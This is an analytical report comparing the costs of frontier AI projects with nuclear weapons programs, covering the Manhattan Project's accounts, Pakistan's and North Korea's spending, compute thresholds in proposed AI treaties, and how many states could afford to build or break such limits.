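# The cost of frontier AI projects compared with nuclear weapons programs

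## Why it matters which states could pay

A frontier AI project tries to build artificial intelligence about as capable as the best in existence. Some researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies now want limits on such projects, and a few of them want limits that bind every country. If some states agreed to limit frontier AI, others might still build it if they could afford to. Nuclear weapons are a natural comparison because they are also expensive and strategically important, and both poor and rich states have paid for them despite other countries' efforts to stop them.

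The number of states that could pay for a frontier AI project affects what an international agreement would need. If only the United States and China could pay, a bargain between them would cover most of the problem. If thirty states could pay, the same bargain would leave gaps, and its members would need inspectors, trade controls and credible threats over most of the world. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt. They give rough estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese deal without enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These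 are guesses based on who is technically close behind, and they don't address who could find the money.

### What the money buys

A frontier AI project pays for specialized chips, data centers, electricity and researchers. Data centers power and cool the chips and link them into large sets called clusters, where the chips do most of their work. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Researchers use a cluster for experiments and, less often, for a training run, the computation that produces one AI model. Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

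*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At half that speed, about 5,000 of them would finish a run of GPT-4's size in three months. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. These figures cover only a single training run, and a project also has to pay for earlier experiments, failed attempts and salaries.

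The costly ingredient in a nuclear weapons program is fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, and enrichment plants have to raise that share, usually to around ninety percent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the spent fuel. Designing the weapon requires less industry but is still demanding, with its own metallurgy and explosives work. The state also needs aircraft or missiles to deliver the weapon. Because these are often funded from a different budget and serve other purposes too, two honest totals for the same program can differ widely.

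In both fields, money helps only once someone knows what to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020) point out in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the American government could have put 40% of GDP into the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem into pieces, such as isotope separation or explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at the same time. By 1942 physicists had done so, and a large budget could speed up the work. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought human-level AI had most likely not reached that stage. If a project aims only to match the best existing AI, there is much less doubt about what to spend money on, because several companies in two countries have already done it with broadly similar methods.

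A nuclear program has a fixed target, while a frontier AI project has to keep up with improving models, and this difference matters for any comparison of cost. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a state that has built a few can stop there or spend more slowly. A state that matched the best AI models of 2023 and then stopped would no longer have a frontier project in 2026.

The other difference is that AI projects depend on fewer suppliers. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips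 need. A state that nobody will supply can still make fissile material at home with years of work, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. So a state may have the money for a frontier AI project but find no supplier willing to sell to it.

### Hiding a project and defying a regime

A state that wants frontier AI against the wishes of others can run a covert project, which it conceals from other states or from inspectors, or a defiant project, which it runs openly while accepting the penalties. Both need chips, power and staff, but the costs differ.

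Secrecy raises the price of nearly everything a covert AI project has to buy, and it limits how large the project can grow before someone notices. It also prevents the project from selling access to its models, as leading AI companies do to recover part of their spending, so the government pays the whole cost.

A defiant project can build one big site and recruit openly. The extra burden falls mostly outside the project's own budget, on exporters, banks and travelers. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, penalties start with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans and go as far as disrupting the offending project, so a defiant state might also have to defend or rebuild its data centers. The harm depends on what the state has to lose. Sanctions could cost a rich country that depends on trade far more than the chips, while a country already under heavy sanctions has less left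 to lose. This is one reason why ranking states by wealth alone can mislead.

A project can also change category. If a covert project is exposed, it becomes a defiant one unless the government abandons it, so a state that plans for secrecy has some reason to budget for penalties as well.

### The limits under discussion

Most of the proposals rely on controlling chips, the input that outsiders can count. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. (At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.) Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory onward, admit inspectors, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Belfield borrows more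 directly from nuclear controls, proposing an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a rule that only states under its safeguards may import advanced chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips are. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

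The 10²⁴ threshold is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about four times the threshold. A state could therefore break such a treaty with a project far smaller than a frontier one. More states could afford a violation than could afford a frontier project, so anyone estimating how many states could pay has to specify which group they are counting.

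No regime of this kind exists as of early December 2026, and governments are not close to one. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will was missing. The debate has grown louder since then. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for binding or shared limits on November 30, and that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the previous round of appeals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, dismissed the Anthropic plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. On the same day Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit but do not include a ceiling on compute. *We need to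 draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents them as the basis of a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The two states that matter most have reached some agreements, but on narrower subjects. At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. In November they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips again that same week. For now, then, the hard limits on anyone's compute are export controls that one country imposes on another. President Trump had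 also told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* contrasts that speech with Burnham's appeal for a single set of global principles.

Fear of other builders influences even people who want to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legal speed limits but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The strength of this reason depends partly on how many such states could pay for it.

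### Two intuitions about the price

Many people argue that because frontier AI is so expensive, an agreement would need only two signatories, or perhaps a few more. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Three years of such growth would multiply the cost by 8 to 43. Very few economies grow fast enough to keep up, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can train at the leaders' pace. Levin and Maas had reached a similar view by looking at the Manhattan Project, which absorbed about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. They judged that only several of the wealthiest states could mount an AI effort on that scale.

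Others start from how quickly computing is getting cheaper and methods are improving. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable, perhaps much more, as algorithms and data get better. Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole analysis on the possibility that dangerous capabilities will require less compute, allowing more actors to violate an agreement. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a usable model in Brazil or Mexico would cost $8–14 million on H100 chips, or $19–32 million on the older A100. Most governments could afford that, but such a model is far from the frontier, as the study stresses, so the estimate doesn't show that Brazil could afford a frontier project.

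A state may not need to pay for training its own model, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run or modify. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British–American government test of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It performed well below the leading American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5.

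The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different prices. Keeping up with the frontier, meaning the best systems of the current year, has become more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of performance has become cheaper. Which price matters for an agreement depends on where the danger lies. If the danger is a rival getting ahead of everyone else, the price of the frontier matters, and few states can pay it. If some level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the price of reaching that level matters, and the agreement will become harder to maintain as that price falls and more states can pay it.

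If an agreement succeeded in stopping its members at today's level, the frontier would stand still, at least in public. The problem would then depend more on the price of matching a fixed capability than on the price of advancing the frontier, and the price of matching today's best models would fall for outsiders every year. It would fall more slowly than it does now, since fewer people would be improving chips and algorithms, which is presumably part of why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. But it would still fall, so an agreement that only two states could afford to break in its first year might be one that more states could afford to break by its tenth.

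Getting from these intuitions to a number requires choosing a measure of cost that works across countries and decades, using it to price both the nuclear programs and a frontier AI project, and adding what secrecy or penalties would cost. The remaining steps are to count the states that could afford the total, project how that count would change as prices change, and test the method on old forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb.

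## Choosing a measure of cost: the Manhattan Project in dollars and as a share of GDP

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is a good case for testing measures of cost because its monthly accounts survive. It cost $2 billion, $30 billion or about $300 billion, depending on the measure. All three figures are valid, but each measure holds something different constant between the 1940s and now. Anyone comparing the bomb with a frontier AI project has to use the same measure for both.

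### The bill in dollars

A Brookings study of the cost of American nuclear weapons puts the Manhattan Project at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $2.2 billion through 1946, after which a civilian commission took over the plants. Both figures are in the dollars of the time, and the extra year accounts for nearly all of the difference.

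Neither total includes the B-29 bomber. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts its research and production at about $3 billion. Adding that would more than double the bill, but the United States built thousands of B-29s and used nearly all of them for ordinary bombing. The work required only for the atomic bomb, which included adapting 46 planes, training their crews and supplying their base, cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, well under one percent of the total.

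The planners expected the project to cost far less. The first estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final bill. Late in 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked President Roosevelt for $400 million. The project eventually cost five times that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. A government deciding whether to start such a program has only the estimate to go on. By the time it knows the real cost, it has already built half the plants and will find it hard to stop. So a count of states that could afford the final bill may leave out some that would start anyway.

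To compare sums from different decades, economists use a deflator, an index of how far prices have risen. Different deflators give different results. The Congressional Research Service used the price index for GDP, which covers everything the economy produces, and got $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Brookings got almost the same number, $21.6 billion, but in 1996 dollars and from a smaller original sum. Prices rose considerably between 1996 and 2008, so the two must have used quite different indexes. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, used an index of production workers' pay, reasoning that most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Pay has risen faster than prices because workers now produce more per hour, so a pay index gives a higher figure for any old building project than a price index does.

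Even for a single target year, the converted cost depends on the price index. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion is about $28 billion in 2025 dollars using the GDP price index and about $37 billion using consumer prices.

Adjusting for inflation does not account for the growth of the economy. US GDP was a little over $200 billion in 1944, so $2 billion was a much larger share of it than $30 billion is of GDP today. Dividing the project's cost by GDP corrects for this. For the project's most expensive year, the Congressional Research Service gives the same 0.4% of GDP that Levin and Maas used, which was 1% of federal spending that year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, applied the 0.4% to the present US economy and got about $122 billion a year. Because 0.4% is a rounded figure, the equivalent could be anywhere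 from $107 billion to $137 billion.

That $122 billion covers only one year. The shares for all the project's years add up to about 1% of one year's GDP, or roughly $300 billion in today's economy. This is at least ten times the cost adjusted with the GDP price index, and the difference reflects sixty to eighty years of economic growth.

The gap between the two kinds of conversion is smaller for more recent programs. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* converts the $25.8 billion cost of the Apollo program, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, to $264 billion in 2019 dollars or to $641 billion as an equal share of GDP, about 2.4 times as much. The choice of conversion should therefore matter less for the Pakistani and North Korean bombs than for the Manhattan Project, though it still matters.

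### Where the money went

Most of the money went into making fissile material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of the $1.89 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, accounted for 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. The rest went to raw materials, other research, overhead and some heavy-water plants.

The official history also splits the cost into plant (73%) and operations (27%). It doesn't define the terms, but Wellerstein thinks "plant" most plausibly means construction and one-off purchases, and "operations" means daily costs such as labor and electricity. At the largest enrichment facility, plant made up 89% of the cost. The Americans were mostly paying for a production system that could go on making bombs, so dividing the total by the number of bombs is misleading. Brookings does this for four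 devices and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but the next bomb from the same facilities would have cost far less.

These shares indicate that the barrier was industrial, and the German program supports the same view. Wellerstein judges that German scientists were not far behind in understanding the physics, but that Germany never came close to an industrial program. Early in 1942 the German army reviewed the work and judged a bomb technically feasible, but decided against an industrial program because it would be too expensive, risky and slow for a war the army expected to win soon.

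What the Americans spent is a poor guide to what a later state would have to pay, because part of it was the price of going first and in a hurry. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work on a large scale, so the army built two enormous plants that used different methods. Together they took 52% of the whole budget. A state that knew in advance which method worked could have built only one, although the Americans did get some use from the second. When neither method performed as hoped, they ran their enrichment plants in sequence, each one further enriching the product of the one before. They also gave up on the centrifuge by 1944, and scientists working in the Soviet Union made it practical only after the war. The Manhattan Project's cost is therefore closer to an upper limit on the lowest price at which a state could get the bomb.

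### One year or the whole program

Total cost is the natural measure for something a state buys once, and a nuclear arsenal is fairly close to that. But governments raise money year by year, and a program competes hardest with other spending in its most expensive year. The Manhattan Project's cost averaged about 0.2% of GDP over five years, half its share in the peak year. The monthly peak was even higher. If spending throughout 1944 had matched August, the most expensive month, the project would have taken about 0.6% of that year's GDP.

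A state can lower its peak annual spending on a bomb by building it more slowly. Wellerstein notes that all the major activity of the Manhattan Project fell within three years, which is still the record for any nuclear weapons program. If the same 1% of a year's GDP had been spread evenly over ten years, the cost would have been 0.1% a year, a small burden for most governments. Slower spending suits a poor state that wants a bomb eventually, but not a frontier AI project, which has to keep pace with competitors and whose chips age. Berg and Ho write off AI hardware over four years, whereas the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford kept operating after the war they were built for. An AI project therefore has a cost per year but no natural total.

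So the comparison needs yearly figures, and these put the peak of Manhattan Project spending in 1944. The official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson prints spending month by month, and Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of the project's director, copied out the figures in a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). By calendar year, they come to $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944, $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946. Spending was highest in August 1944, at $111 million. Brookings also gives 1944 as the peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at $100 million a month by the middle of that year. A note in the Congressional Research Service report dates the peak to 1946, although it cites the same official history.

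Using fiscal years doesn't make the 1946 date correct either. At the time, the federal fiscal year ran from July to June and was named after the year in which it ended. The table below totals the monthly figures by fiscal year and shows them as shares of GDP and of federal outlays, using data from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*.

| Fiscal year | Project spending | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
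|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | $77 million | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 1944 | $730 million | 0.36% | 0.8% |
| 1945 | $857 million | 0.40% | 0.9% |
| 1946 | $356 million | 0.17% | 0.6% |

The two percentages in the congressional report cannot both be for 1946. If a program takes 0.4% of GDP and 1% of government spending, the government must be spending about 40% of GDP. The American government spent that much in 1944 and 1945, but by fiscal 1946 its spending had fallen to 26% of GDP. The 0.4% figure is therefore sound but misdated.

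The United States put 0.4% of GDP into a secret weapon in the middle of a world war, when few members of Congress knew about the project and their leaders had given the War Department something close to a blank check. The date matters to the precedent because the fighting was all but over by fiscal 1946, and a democracy spending that share in peacetime would be strong evidence that other governments could do the same.

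### GDP or the government's budget

There is a good case for dividing by the government's budget instead of GDP, because governments pay for weapons out of their budgets. A state that collects little tax may be unable to raise even a small share of its GDP. The size of the budget also matters for secrecy, since officials have to hide the money among other spending.

Government budgets vary too much in size for a project's budget share to be a useful measure of its cost. According to the federal government's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, US federal outlays rose from 11.7% of GDP in 1941 to 42.7% in 1944. In 2023 they were about 23%. A program costing 0.4% of GDP would therefore have taken about 3.4% of the budget in 1941, 0.9% in 1944, and 1.8% in 2023, even though the economic burden was the same each time. A budget share also depends on accounting. Congress has moved Social Security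 and the Postal Service off the main budget, for example, and a government could fund a project through a company it owns. Private companies pay for today's frontier AI projects, so most of the cost would not appear in a government budget.

In 1966, its peak year, Apollo took 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project, but 2.2% of federal outlays, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share. This is because outlays were only 18.3% of GDP that year, a much smaller share than during the war. Apollo therefore looks like a much bigger commitment than the bomb when measured against the budget rather than the economy.

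Estimates of Apollo's peak cost also depend on whether they include the rest of NASA, the American space agency. Berg and Ho give a peak of 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year today, which is double the Congressional Research Service's 0.4%. Both are about right, because the first covers all of NASA and the second covers Apollo alone. NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, and the budget was 18.3% of GDP, which puts the agency's share of GDP at 0.8%. (The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's funding that year as $4.5 billion, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. That would make NASA's share only 0.6%, so the $4.5 billion probably leaves out part of the agency's budget.) Berg and Ho label their number correctly, but they then use the $244 billion to work out how much computing a national AI project could buy. A reader who takes that project to be on the scale of Apollo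 alone will be off by a factor of two.

Estimates of Apollo's total cost vary for similar reasons. The Congressional Research Service starts from $19.4 billion and mentions another NASA figure of $25.4 billion with no breakdown. Dreier's $25.8 billion includes $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead. Similarly, a total for an AI project that covers chips and electricity but leaves out buildings and staff will look low beside the full cost of a nuclear program.

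### Market-rate or PPP GDP

For countries other than the United States, GDP can be measured in dollars in two ways. Market-rate GDP converts a country's output into dollars at exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) GDP adjusts for the fact that haircuts, rent and construction work are cheaper in poor countries, where it is often two or three times as large as market-rate GDP. The two figures are the same for the United States because economists use American prices as the base.

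When a state's actual spending is on record, the choice of measure hardly matters, because an analyst can divide, for example, rupees spent by rupees of GDP without using an exchange rate. The choice matters when an analyst estimates a project's cost at American prices and then asks how large a burden that cost would be for another country. Anyone estimating the spread of frontier AI has to do this, and analysts of secretive nuclear programs often have to as well.

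The right measure of cost depends on what the project buys. Chips and much of the equipment that powers and cools them sell at world prices, because their makers don't charge poorer customers less. Leading AI researchers can work abroad, which pulls their pay toward world levels too. Guards, builders and most technicians earn local wages.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a project would cost *C* in the United States, a fraction *m* of it goes on things that carry world prices, and everything else is *k* times cheaper locally. The state then pays:

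*C* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) / *k*)

Suppose an imaginary country has a market-rate GDP of $300 billion and a PPP GDP of $900 billion, so its local prices are a third of American ones. It plans a project that would cost $10 billion in the United States. Berg and Ho assume that hardware makes up about 80% of the cost of owning AI computing power. If that 80% is bought at world prices and the rest at local prices, the project costs the country $8.7 billion, or 2.9% of its market-rate GDP. Dividing the American price by market-rate GDP gives 3.3%, which is a little too high, while dividing it by PPP GDP gives 1.1%, which is much too low.

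With the proportions reversed, only 20% of the $10 billion is spent at world prices and local workers supply the rest. This is closer to a nuclear program that a state builds mostly by itself. The real cost falls to $4.7 billion, or 1.6% of market-rate GDP, and the PPP figure of 1.1% is now the better approximation. A country that appears able to afford both projects by PPP might in practice be able to afford the bomb but not the chips.

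Market-rate GDP probably understates what China can do in AI, because China makes some of its own AI chips and so keeps more of its spending at home than a country that imports all its chips.

### The measure from here on

The rest of the comparison uses yearly cost as a share of GDP at market exchange rates. For a finished nuclear program, it uses the most expensive year, or the peak-year share. For an AI project, it uses the year under discussion, because the cost of keeping up has so far risen every year.

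This measure has several weaknesses, which don't all bias estimates in the same direction. If an analyst has priced a poor country's nuclear program at foreign costs, dividing by market-rate GDP overstates the sacrifice. Assuming that other governments would accept the same sacrifice for AI then makes the count of states too high. GDP is also a poor guide to whether a state has the foreign currency it needs to buy chips, which a country with few exports may lack. Nor does GDP show how much of it a particular government can tax or borrow.

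A share of GDP can also hide shortages of labor and materials. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, but Wellerstein reports a 1943 estimate that the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel. A smaller economy might have had the money for such a program but too few construction workers. For AI, chips would more likely be scarce.

A share of GDP also has to be read alongside the dollar amount it represents. In the imaginary country above, 0.4% of GDP would raise $1.2 billion a year, about a hundredth of what the same share raises in the United States, and both countries would be buying the same chips. A small state could match the share of GDP that the United States spent in 1944 and still be far from the frontier. To reach it, the state would have to spend a much larger share. The Manhattan Project can't show how large a share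 a government would accept, because the United States was rich enough to fund it without testing that limit.

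## What Pakistan and North Korea paid for nuclear weapons

Pakistan and North Korea were both poor when they built nuclear weapons, and richer states tried to stop them. Their programs are therefore better evidence than the Manhattan Project of how much a poor government will give up for a weapon it badly wants. However, their cost figures are much less reliable. Neither government publishes a nuclear budget, outside estimates for the same program can differ by a factor of ten or more, and many published numbers come from the same few guesses.

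### Pakistan's first weapons

Pakistan started its weapons program in 1972 and held its first nuclear tests in May 1998, but it probably had a usable weapon long before then. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes a television interview with A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Khan said that the plant first enriched uranium in April 1978 and reached 90% enrichment by early 1983, and that in December 1984 he told the president a weapon could be exploded at a week's notice. Khan was promoting his own role, but if his dates are roughly right, most of the cost of the first weapon fell before 1985, and later spending went on more material, other designs and missiles.

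Estimates of the total cost of Pakistan's program range from $250 million to $12 billion. The low figure comes from a magazine interview with General Mirza Aslam Beg, a former army chief, cited in Dawn's *KRL audit report submitted to NCA*. It can't cover much more than A. Q. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta. Khan reportedly put the laboratory's budget at $20–25 million a year in 1990, and ten to twelve years at that rate would use up the whole $250 million, leaving nothing for mines, bomb design or missiles.

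The $12 billion figure is Hari Sud's estimate for 1978 to 1989. *The Price of Nonconventional Security*, by the economist Asim Bashir Khan (2016), reproduces Sud's breakdown, in which the labor cost looks too high. Sud allows $2 billion for 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years, or about $18,500 per person per year. Asim Khan's own figures for 2014–15 imply about $3,200 per employee. The later workforce presumably includes many lower-paid guards and technicians, but wages had also had 25 years to rise. Sud seems to have assumed that Pakistani workers were paid close to foreign rates. A program costing $1 billion a year would also have taken more than 3% of Pakistan's GDP, equal to roughly half its military spending at the time.

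Two figures in between are more useful. In February 1975, officials asked Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto for $450 million to pay for uranium processing, a centrifuge plant at Kahuta and weapon design. World Bank data put Pakistan's GDP at about $11 billion that year and $31 billion in 1984, at market exchange rates. The request was therefore 4% of one year's GDP, or about 0.2% a year if the government spread it over ten years. But it was only a request, and early estimates for the Manhattan Project were too low by a factor of five or more. (Asim Khan converts the $450 million to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars. American prices rose a little more than fourfold over those forty years, so the right answer is about $2 billion, and the paper's other conversions are too high in the same way.)

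The other figure comes from an unnamed Pakistani official, who said that the country had spent about $3.2 billion on nuclear weapons and missiles in the 32 years since the early 1970s, that is, until around 2004. President Pervez Musharraf claimed in 2004 that the government had spent more on the weapons in the previous three or four years than in the previous thirty, according to *Pakistan* by the Princeton physicist Zia Mian. If both statements are true, Pakistan spent less than $1.6 billion before about 2000, including all the work of developing the bomb and the 1998 tests. That would average a little under 0.2% of GDP a year.

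Together the two statements imply spending of at least $400 million a year in the early 2000s. This is fairly consistent with a separate estimate of $300–400 million a year that a retired general, Mahmud Ali Durrani, gave in 2001. All these figures come from insiders describing a secret program, and nobody outside can check them. The official also said that the program had taken 2% of the national budget. If the budget was about a fifth of GDP, that would be 0.4% of GDP, while the $3.2 billion is only about 0.25%.

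No public source breaks down Pakistan's nuclear spending by year, so its peak annual share of GDP before the tests is unknown. The Manhattan Project's peak was about twice its average. The same ratio would put Pakistan's peak at 0.3–0.4% of GDP, although Pakistan's program was slower and its spending may well have been more even.

These sums leave out what other countries gave. According to A. Q. Khan, China supplied 15 tonnes of the uranium gas that centrifuges use, a weapon design, and 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. American aid, which Mian puts at $34 billion since 2001, eased pressure on Pakistan's budget even where none of it went to nuclear work. The estimates may fairly reflect what Pakistan itself spent, but they understate what the same program would cost a state without such help.

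### Why copying was cheaper

Pakistan could spend so little partly because others had already paid for the research. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine has only a small effect, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them. The expensive part was developing a machine that could spin that fast for years without breaking. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, had done this by the 1970s. A. Q. Khan, who had worked for one of its Dutch contractors, took the designs to Pakistan.

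Pakistan copied a method that already worked on an industrial scale, so it didn't have to search for one. The Americans' search had led them to build a second enormous plant. Centrifuges also need only a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion, one of the American methods, consumed. And Pakistan could add centrifuges gradually as money and parts arrived, whereas a diffusion plant has to be huge before it is any use.

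Importing parts also saved money, because suppliers that already served other industries had spread the cost of factories and training over many buyers. A country that makes every specialized component itself has to build the factories and train the workers for a single customer. Pakistan also bought long-range missiles from North Korea instead of developing its own. A. Q. Khan said the deal cost less than $50 million, but another account puts it at $200 million, so the price is uncertain.

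A more recent plan gives some idea of what an enrichment plant costs once the design is settled. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a civil plant that Pakistan expected to cost 14.2 billion rupees, or about $128 million, with 39% in foreign currency. If the part not paid for in foreign currency would cost three times as much in the United States, the whole plant would cost about $280 million there. The plant was meant to make reactor fuel, and projects tend to cost more than planned. Even so, the estimate is well below the cost of Oak Ridge, which was about $1.2 billion in 1940s dollars.

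American prices in the 1980s and 1990s were six to eight times those of 1945, so the $1.6 billion that Pakistan may have spent before 2000 was worth about $200–270 million in 1945 dollars, around an eighth of the Manhattan Project's cost. Copying explains only part of that gap, since Pakistan also had cheap labor, gifts from China and a much smaller plant.

Pakistan took nearly ten years to get from the 1975 request to a usable weapon, and it was copying technology that was already several years old. Neither the delay nor the age of the technology mattered much for a bomb. A state that copied last year's best AI model would similarly save money, but it would still be a year behind the frontier.

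### The yearly cost of Pakistan's arsenal

The most often quoted figures for Pakistan are $2.2 billion for 2011 and about $2.5 billion for 2012, each about 1% of GDP. Both are probably higher than what the government spent.

The $2.2 billion comes from Blair and Brown (2011), *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion per Decade*, a study for Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. This "full" cost includes damage to health and the environment that the government had not paid for and might never pay for. Their "core" cost, for building and running the arsenal and its missiles, is based on a Pakistani journalist's figures for 2009: $300 million for the atomic energy commission and $481 million for missiles. More than half of the $2.2 billion is therefore an estimate of damage, and Blair and Brown don't show how they calculated it.

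Their table and text also disagree about what Pakistan spent in 2011. The text gives a core cost of $800 million and a full cost of $2 billion, while the table gives $1.8 billion and $2.2 billion. The text's core cost is more likely to be right, because they assume that budget pressure was holding spending down that year, but the table shows it more than doubling. An $800 million program would have taken 0.4% of Pakistan's GDP.

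The $2.5 billion comes from an article that Mian wrote with M. V. Ramana. Asim Khan objects that this and the other high estimates lack a clear method, and he builds his own from its components. For 2014–15 he adds $600 million for the atomic energy commission, the nuclear regulator and the space agency, $172 million for nuclear-related imports, and $381 million for the pay of 120,000 people. The total is about $1.15 billion, which includes some spending on civilian nuclear power. He puts this at about 1% of GDP, but Pakistan's GDP was around $270 billion, so the share was again 0.4%.

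*Premeditated* (2026), the annual spending report of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), gives the newest estimate of Pakistan's nuclear weapons spending, $1.5 billion for 2025. That is about 0.4% of a GDP of roughly $400 billion. ICAN calculated the estimate as 10% of military spending, a share it supports with a 2016 parliamentary report that gives 9.8%.

The agreement on 0.4% of GDP is weaker evidence than it seems, because Blair and Brown's core cost also equals a tenth of the defense budget, and other writers have reused that proportion. Asim Khan's estimate uses separate data, and Durrani's 2001 estimate, which comes to 0.4–0.5% of GDP, presumably does too.

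Mian writes that nobody can reliably estimate the program's cost, so the $2.5 billion estimate is uncertain. He thinks the program is probably not a large share of military spending, and that Pakistan could feasibly spend a few billion dollars a year on it. Pakistan's total military spending, which sets an upper limit, was about $15 billion in 2025, a little under 4% of GDP. Even if nuclear weapons took a quarter of that instead of a tenth, they would cost less than 1% of GDP.

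### The South Korean totals for North Korea

Most estimates of North Korea's total spending come from South Korea. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded think tank, estimates the total at $1.1–1.6 billion over about fifty years, including six nuclear tests, according to The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve*. Reactors, fuel plants and uranium processing account for $600–700 million of this, and centrifuges and an enrichment plant for another $200–400 million. Yang's *How Much Did North Korea Spend on Missiles Despite Economic Failure?* gives a nearly identical total and also lists $160–230 million for weapon experiments and $100–200 million for basic research on nuclear fusion.

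The estimated total has barely risen as the program has grown. In January 2016, UPI reported a South Korean estimate of $1.1–1.5 billion for the program up to its third test in 2013. The later estimate covers three more tests and years of further production, but is only $1.1–1.6 billion. The institute puts the cost of a single test at $110–160 million. Six tests would then have cost $660–960 million, which fits within the total only if nearly all the other items are at the low end of their ranges.

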